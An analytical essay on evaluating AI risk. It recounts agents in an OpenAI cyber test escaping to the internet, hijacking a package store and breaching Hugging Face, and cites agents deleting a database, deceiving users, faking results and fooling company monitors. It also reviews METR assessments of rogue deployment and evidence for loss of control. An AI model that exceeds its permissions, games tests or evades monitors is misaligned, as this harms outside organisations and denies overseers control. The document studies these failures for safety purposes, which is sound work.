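| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using message boards |
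| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic knocked out the package store, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | It shut the agents out |
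| 19 July | A tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The warning shots that titotal predicted did come. In early July the agents made the clumsy mistake of overloading a service they had secretly taken over. But the people who saw the warnings did not treat them as a sign that the agents would attack somebody else. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

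OpenAI responded to the July outage by fixing the flaw that had given agents control of the store and removing the shared password they had used. The rebuilt store was online on 6 July, and within two days agents had found another way onto the internet. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. So they fixed the flaw without changing the behaviour that had led agents to find it.

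OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own part in the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI discovered the connection only because agents were by then breaking into its own internal systems, where they read 956 stored secrets on 19 July. Some of these agents used a different research model, and the delay gave them a head start because they found a stolen key and working code that earlier agents had left behind.

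Hugging Face's defenders were faster, noticing the intrusion within about two days, over a weekend, with a system that uses AI to sort security alerts. They then asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The attacking agents were running without such filters. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

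Something besides detection also limited the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and all 11 of the most important coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents shut them down, but they don't know what. Activity had already fallen a lot when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

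OpenAI's response to the attack supports the detection form of the argument better than events before the attack do. OpenAI locked away the research model, blocked the test and began to expand the automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is a judgement in hindsight about a system that did not face the actual attack, but OpenAI's response, which came only after a break-in at another company, is the kind titotal expects a warning shot to bring.

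### Access by skill, by accident and by permission

The attack counts against the access form of the claim. OpenAI withheld internet access, but the agents obtained it anyway, so in the earlier formula g was zero and s was nonzero. The quality of the barrier therefore had more effect than the decision to refuse access.

The agents relied on other people's carelessness for several steps, as many human attackers do. Finding previously unknown flaws in the package store took considerable skill, but the agents also used passwords that strangers had left in public and a cloud sandbox whose owner had not required a login.

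At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cyber tests. Staff had misconfigured the tests, so the models could reach the internet without escaping from a closed environment. The incident is therefore weaker evidence that agents can escape, but it does show that they could break into real organisations once they were online. One model stopped itself, which limited the harm even though its skills had not failed and no defender had acted.

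AISI reported that agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs of a routine cyber evaluation. In one incident, the attack depended on a software maintainer accepting malicious code, and it failed because the maintainer rejected it. A maintainer can refuse code that looks suspicious or is unwanted, even if the code isn't bad. However, a maintainer who accepts changes without reading them would not have stopped the attack.

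In July 2025, by contrast, an agent built by Replit, a coding platform, made a bad mistake during ordinary software work and deleted a customer's live database. It already had permission to change the database, so it didn't need an exploit or a stolen password.

These cases call for different precautions. Tighter permissions could have protected the Replit customer's database, and a more reliable agent would have been less likely to delete it. Neither change would necessarily have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents involved were already supposed to have tight permissions, and more reliable agents might have broken in sooner.

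### How much the test conditions explain

A reader could reasonably object that most of these incidents happened in artificial conditions. The testers told the agents to hack something, removed the usual safeguards and, in OpenAI's case, unknowingly gave some agents impossible tasks. An agent that processes expense claims for an office does not face these conditions.

OpenAI has some evidence for the objection. After the attack, it built a test of how often agents compromise systems outside their assignment while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents got the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before an agent takes them, on records from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.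 Wijk and colleagues think the missing cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions, but they did not examine whether the classifiers would have stopped the attack.

Cutting the number of agents a hundredfold could cut the chance of a successful attack by much more than that. In the three-step example, 700 agents that share their successes complete the attack 99.7% of the time. Seven agents complete it only 0.03% of the time, because at each step it is unlikely that any of them will succeed. But this protection depends on the agents being weak. If each had a 10% chance at each step, seven of them would complete the attack 14% of the time.

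The objection therefore applies to how often agents would start such an attack in ordinary use. It is a good reason not to conclude from the Hugging Face case that office agents are likely to attack strangers. It also partly applies to the Anthropic and AISI cases, since those agents were in cybersecurity tests too.

OpenAI's report describes earlier incidents, some of which began with harmless tasks. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open, so it tried to reach the internet by breaking through the package store, but failed. A few days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database tried to find it using somebody else's exposed Hugging Face password. Another had to change the time on a post on a practice social media site. The site offered no way to do this, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine. Nobody had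 asked these agents to hack anything. They were still in training and lacked some of the safeguards of a finished product, so their behavior doesn't show what customers would see.

The objection doesn't apply to Replit at all, because the customer was using a product for its intended purpose.

The Hugging Face attack is a poor guide to how agents behave in office work but a better guide to deliberate misuse, because a criminal would also give an agent an offensive goal and try to remove its safeguards. The agents chose Hugging Face themselves, found the flaws and adapted when a route closed. Someone with fewer scruples and a clearer purpose could have used similar agents to do more damage.

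Testing is also risky, because developers have to run powerful models with safeguards off to find out what they can do. OpenAI was doing this when the agents reached other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, and the practical effect on Hugging Face was the same as if the attack had not begun as a test.

### What case reports cannot establish

A case report can prove that something is possible. This attack showed that a group of agents can organise itself and break into a well-known technology company without being told to, which people could reasonably have doubted before July 2026. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of its kind.

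It is much harder to say how often this happens. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched, so outsiders can't calculate what share of them joined the attack. That share would be misleading anyway, because agents joined after seeing others do so. In a sense, all 700 took part in a single attack, and one event gives almost no basis for estimating a rate.

AISI's report is unusual because it gives the total number of runs. Agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14% if the runs were independent. At 8% per run, ten independent runs would have a 57% chance of including at least one unauthorised action. This estimate applies only to the agents in that evaluation and does not distinguish minor actions from dangerous ones.

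Other collections of incidents have no such base. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. These cases show that the Hugging Face attack was not a complete anomaly. But the count can't establish whether such behaviour is becoming more common, since developers run more agents every month and may also be looking harder for it. The count also omits incidents that nobody noticed, which may be the ones in which the agents were most competent.

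The companies involved also control most of the evidence. OpenAI had reasons to stress that its products have safeguards the test lacked, although its report contains much that embarrasses it. Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and agreed the questions with them beforehand. It could also remove non-public information, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not examine earlier training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems or the quality of its response. They also admit that they made some editorial choices because they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

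Unreliable AI also affected the investigation. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Those agents missed a lot of data in one early analysis and invented differences between datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose records they were reading. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

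METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, which would help show how often the behaviour recurs and what causes it. In this case, the investigators could not rerun the agent in the same situation because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack.

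## Risk assessments: what evaluators and developers measure

A company has to decide whether to release a model before it can see what harm the model causes, so it has to infer the danger from test scores. Some of these inferences are based on the model's general capability, and others on its skill at the specific tasks that a harm requires.

### From a time horizon to a judgement of risk

METR based its 2025 risk assessments of two OpenAI models on the models' general ability. GPT-5, released that August, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November, had one of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR judged that these models, and gradual improvements on them, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe in either of two specific ways.

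METR sees both the automation of AI research and rogue replication as precursors of an AI takeover. It defined the first as making AI researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise setting off a very rapid rise in capabilities. In rogue replication, an AI system obtains the resources it needs to run without people, keeps them and evades attempts to shut it down.

METR first confirmed that Codex-Max's horizon fitted the trend in earlier models. It then estimated how long OpenAI's horizons could plausibly become within six months. To do this, it resampled its data many times, projected a growth rate from each sample, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using equally good models internally before the release. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought most ways of doing the calculation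 would give less than 20 hours.

Finally, METR considered what an agent with a horizon that long could do. It would still fail more than half the time at tasks that take a software engineer over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash game by interacting with it. Its 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long. METR argued that this was too unreliable for a tenfold speed-up, because people would still have to check the work. If checking and correcting takes a fraction f of the time the work originally took, the speed-up can't exceed 1/f, however fast the agent is. METR thought f was probably above a tenth in at least some kinds of work, which would rule out a tenfold speed-up there. Rogue replication would require even more dependable agents, because they would have to run complicated operations while police and fraud teams tried to stop them.

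The time horizon was only part of METR's case. METR had seen agents solve hour-long coding problems and then make catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. It had also found that an agent's code for real software projects often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review (METR, 2025). It therefore treated benchmark results as a rough upper limit on what agents could do in the real world.

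METR also checked whether it might have underestimated Codex-Max. The model's horizon rose to 3 hours 50 minutes when METR counted cheating as success, and to 3 hours 28 minutes when it dropped seven faulty tasks. Neither change affected the conclusion. METR read the model's reasoning for signs that it was hiding its abilities and found none, though it called this evidence weak. OpenAI assured METR that it had not suppressed the model's capabilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not independently verify these assurances, and its conclusion assumed they were true.

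METR's one large caveat was that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing could break the trend. It had also been making projections for only about eight months.

The Decoder reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to score above 16 hours. It passed METR's deliberately pessimistic projection within about two months of the date the projection applied to. This doesn't refute the projection, which covered OpenAI's models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was below the projected figure if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success.

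### What a general measure can rule out

METR's horizon is reasonably good evidence about the automation of AI research. Its tasks are mostly software engineering and machine learning, which is what AI researchers do, and a tenfold speed-up requires an agent to do nearly all of that work well. If the agent were bad at a quarter of the work, people would have to do that quarter, and research would speed up at most fourfold. Rogue replication also depends on many skills. When a harm requires broad competence, a measure that combines many tasks can give some reassurance.

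Exploit writing requires much less breadth, so an agent with a modest average score may still be able to do it. METR assumes that agents do worse in the real world than on benchmarks, but that gap is probably smaller for exploits. METR did not claim that its 2025 judgements covered exploit writing, and it explicitly excluded persuasion and misuse, including chemical and biological weapons. Citing "low risk" from those assessments as a verdict on hacking therefore goes beyond what METR claimed.

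Developers also base risk assessments on comparisons of overall capability. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties and was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating every test for each new model. But a model that is no more capable overall can still be much better at one thing. GPT-5.4, for example, was much better at exploits than Claude Opus 4.7, although its puzzle scores nearly matched those of Opus 4.7.

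### What METR has concluded since

METR's later assessments rely less on a single horizon. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate AI research before it could automate all of it.

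METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. The absence of such reports is useful evidence about a model that many people have used for months, but it can't help much before a release.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a broader assessment of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It examines their means, motive and opportunity for a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates without anyone's knowledge or approval. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust.

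This judgement drew on the agents' uneven abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, such as finding vulnerabilities, if progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, so METR thought they could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR could not have supported either half of its conclusion with an average of the strong and weak skills.

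On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or seem to finish. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent doing something egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Since companies can similarly read an agent's written reasoning, METR thought current models would find the monitors very hard to beat.

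METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that July coordinated for days without OpenAI understanding what was happening, but they were not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had launched them.

METR acknowledges that the exercise had limits. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not defend well and that mattered little to its conclusions, partly because it depends on good relations with these companies.

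In its June 2026 assessment of Sol, METR reached much the same conclusions as in its 2025 assessments, though it had no time-horizon estimate it trusted. It concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR has since proposed, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, that developers provide evidence on what internal incidents show about alignment, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A success rate on a fixed set of tasks is not enough to answer any of these questions.

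### Levels for one danger at a time

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly define danger by domain. OpenAI's has two upper levels for cybersecurity, reproduced in a comparison by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A model reaches the High level if it removes a bottleneck that keeps attackers from scaling up. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

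OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

Neither definition requires a model to be good at office work, so both avoid the main weakness of an average. But they still leave a lot to judgement, including how many systems count as "many" and how well defended those systems must be. Astra solved none of the hardest challenges in Irregular's tests, yet OpenAI put it at the highest level. These results are compatible, since Irregular's top category may demand more than OpenAI's definition does. But a Critical rating is partly a decision about precautions, so nobody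 could calculate it from a benchmark score.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for help with non-novel weapons and one for help with novel ones. The distinction is useful because a person copying a known weapon needs different help from a team designing a new one, so a single biology score isn't enough to assess both risks.

Risk can also change when the model's skill doesn't. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post on Anthropic's second company-wide risk assessment, notes that the company's rating for non-novel weapons had worsened, though it was still no higher than "low". The rating worsened because of an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to catch dangerous requests, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the hazard was the same, but the safeguards were weaker than people had thought.

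The EU AI Act starts from a much cruder measure, training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it, though the developer can try to rebut this. Training compute is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before the model exists. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. One model could learn to write exploits while another trained with the same amount of compute learned to translate poetry. Better agent software can also make a model more dangerous without changing its training compute.

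The presumption makes more sense as a way to decide which developers must do further work. The EU's Code of Practice for such models then names four systemic risks that developers must assess, including loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies follow a similar order, using compute to decide which models to look at and then comparing each with an earlier model to see whether its relevant abilities have changed materially.

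### How far a skill is from a harm

Even an accurate score for hacking skill does not measure risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that evaluators usually identify a dangerous capability and test how well a model performs it, but don't assess whether attackers would adopt the capability or how much damage it would do. Attackers are more likely to adopt it if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more people, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who adopts it, and on whether it allows new kinds of attack or brings in new attackers.

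Lukošiūtė and Swanda give the example of phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Many researchers had shown that language models can write convincing phishing emails. But the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Another organisation recorded a sudden fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had been holding criminals back. Some scammers may not want a convincing email, because an obvious scam attracts only the most gullible victims.

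Anthropic's reports on misuse show that attackers have adopted AI much more widely since then, so the phishing figures are a poor guide to 2026. The argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on those figures.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar idea as "distance to harm", meaning how far a particular person is from being able to cause a particular harm. Causing it may take expertise, money, materials and access, among other things. People differ in which of these they already have, and AI can provide some of what they lack. The distance also depends on how difficult the harm is to achieve, but not on how bad it would be.

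An evaluator would therefore have to name the harm, the person and the obstacle that AI removes, and say which obstacles remain. CSIS gives the biological example of a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Yet the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant effect on whether beginners could complete the core work. The models seem to have helped non-experts plan the work without enabling most beginners to complete it.

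Experts start with much more skill than beginners. CSIS also describes researchers who used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. A success rate of about 5% would be far too low for an office agent, but these researchers could test the candidates and discard the failures. They also needed specially adapted models and a good deal of laboratory work, which a beginner would not be able to provide.

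SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to quantify pathways like these for cyberattacks. Its models divide an attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage follows. As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal groups each attack five companies a year and succeed 2% of the time, which makes ten successful attacks. Cheap agents then attract another 100 groups and let each group attack 20 companies, but the agents are unreliable and the success rate falls to 1.5%. The groups now make 4,000 attempts and break into 60 companies, six times as many as before, even though each attempt is less likely to succeed.

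### A pathway in five stages

The same approach can show what happens when a person and an agent divide the work. Suppose an attack has five stages that must all succeed, and that an agent and a person have these invented chances of completing each one:

| Stage | Agent | Person | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Write an exploit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Get into the network | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
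| Stay unnoticed | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Use the access | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Whole attack | 0.36% | 0.29% | 8.6% |

The agent alone completes about one attack in 280, and the person alone about one in 350. If they work together and the better of the two does each stage, they complete about one in 12, which is 24 times the agent's chance and 30 times the person's. Testing only the agent would miss almost all of the risk from the two working together.

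The example also shows why it matters which skill improves. Suppose a new version of the agent gets better at staying unnoticed, from 0.1 to 0.7. Its average over the five stages rises from 38% to 50%, and its chance of completing the attack alone rises sevenfold, to 2.5%. The team's chance of success doesn't change, because the person was already better at that stage. If the new version instead gets better at entering the network, from 0.4 to 0.8, its average rises less, to 46%, but the team's chance doubles to 17%.

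So people should watch the agent's weakest stages if they are worried about agents acting alone, or the stages where this criminal needs help if they are worried about the criminal. The average across stages would mislead them about which new version is more dangerous in the criminal's hands.

These figures are more precise than any real estimate could be. If every number in the last column were 10% too high, the true chance would be 5.1%, and if they were all 10% too low, it would be about 14%. The calculation also assumes that the stages are independent, that nobody retries, and that the person knows which stages to hand over and loses nothing by doing so. In contrast, the operators behind GTG-1002 had to check findings that Claude had invented.

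Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to any universal formula that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access, because the relevant factors depend on the route to harm. For example, people can do severe damage by misusing a system that has little autonomy. They also argue that every step needs its own evidence, since proof that an AI can start something harmful doesn't show that the harm would spread or that people would fail to stop it. Their subject is human extinction, but both points apply to the five-stage attack, where blocking one stage protects the company only if the attacker has no other way in.

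### How good is the evidence for loss of control?

The stages are much harder to quantify when the harm is loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that an AI system might need for this to happen, such as strategic deception, reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way) and autonomous replication. It evaluates how good the evidence is for each property.

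Three of the reviewers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property, whether it covered the property's full range and whether its results would carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A serious failure on any of these criteria made a study's evidence "speculative". Studies with milder problems could support only a rating of "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible" for a property.

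| Property | Judgement of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible |
| Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control as a whole to be "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so it doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. Deception has the broadest support, with seven assessments of studies, but the models may have been imitating patterns in artificial prompts rather than pursuing a goal. The two studies of replication provide opposing evidence. The strongest study of situational awareness, a model's knowledge about itself, counts against it, and memorisation could explain the results of the two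 positive studies.

None of the 19 studies had high external validity, so none gave good grounds for expecting the same result in real use. Studies of the most dangerous properties may always have this weakness. For example, a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape and copy itself would require letting it try, which no responsible researcher would do.

The review's evidence is also old for this field, covering systems available up to mid-2025. It doesn't include the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents on a real network broke rules to do well on a test. That attack is better evidence of reward hacking outside the laboratory than any single experiment in the review, though the test conditions were still unusual.

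Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, so the sample probably contains too many striking positive results. Even this sample gave only weak support. They also assessed each property separately and did not model how the properties combine. When a harm requires several properties, the combination could matter as much as it does in the five-stage attack. For example, low scores on replication would be somewhat reassuring about an agent acting alone, but less so if a person were willing to copy the agent to new machines.

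### Where domain tests fall short

Measuring each domain separately fixes the main fault of an average, but its most basic problem is that evaluators find dangerous skills only in the domains they test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) finds it odd that Anthropic left cyber risks out of the core threat models in its August 2026 assessment. He understands the reason, that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice.

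The same gap can appear inside a domain that companies do test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies' cyber thresholds mostly concern help for low-skilled attackers and fully automated attacks. Companies generally have no threshold for AI use by highly skilled, well-funded attackers, although those attackers may be able to cause the most harm. A model could be unable to make beginners competent or complete an attack alone, yet still supply the one thing that an expert team lacks. Kaplan and Garrick would put such cases in their category for scenarios that nobody has thought of, which no benchmark covers.

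A domain test also measures only what the evaluators manage to get out of the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that a benchmark's agent software is just one of many setups an attacker might use. Results can differ greatly between setups. METR's preliminary estimate of Codex-Max's horizon was below one hour in OpenAI's own Codex software, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's software. An evaluator who tries only a weaker setup can therefore underestimate the model's ability. This problem affects general tests too, but it matters more for a dangerous skill because an attacker needs only one good setup.

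A reassuring result in one domain could also distract people from rising general ability. Suppose a model fails every test for dangerous chemistry, and its successor fails the same tests but is much better at planning, programming and learning from mistakes. The successor may need only a little training or better tools to become good at chemistry. This is a realistic worry because Epoch AI found that benchmark scores tend to rise together, and Morris and colleagues treat a rising floor as an early warning for the same reason.

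AISI partly addresses this by running separate tests for precursor skills and for simplified versions of AI research and self-replication. Evaluators can then see those skills improve before the full dangerous capability appears.

It is harder to get that warning from general measures when models outgrow them. METR says that when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. Even so, by June it could not get a robust time-horizon estimate for Sol. According to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research have also reached their ceiling, and the company is noticeably less confident than before in its "low" rating for automated research.

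CSIS recommends repeating evaluations whenever a model's performance changes materially. A jump in general ability would be a good reason to repeat them, including in domains where earlier versions were harmless. But if models already get the top score on the general test, evaluators may not see the jump, and they would have to repeat the domain tests on a schedule.
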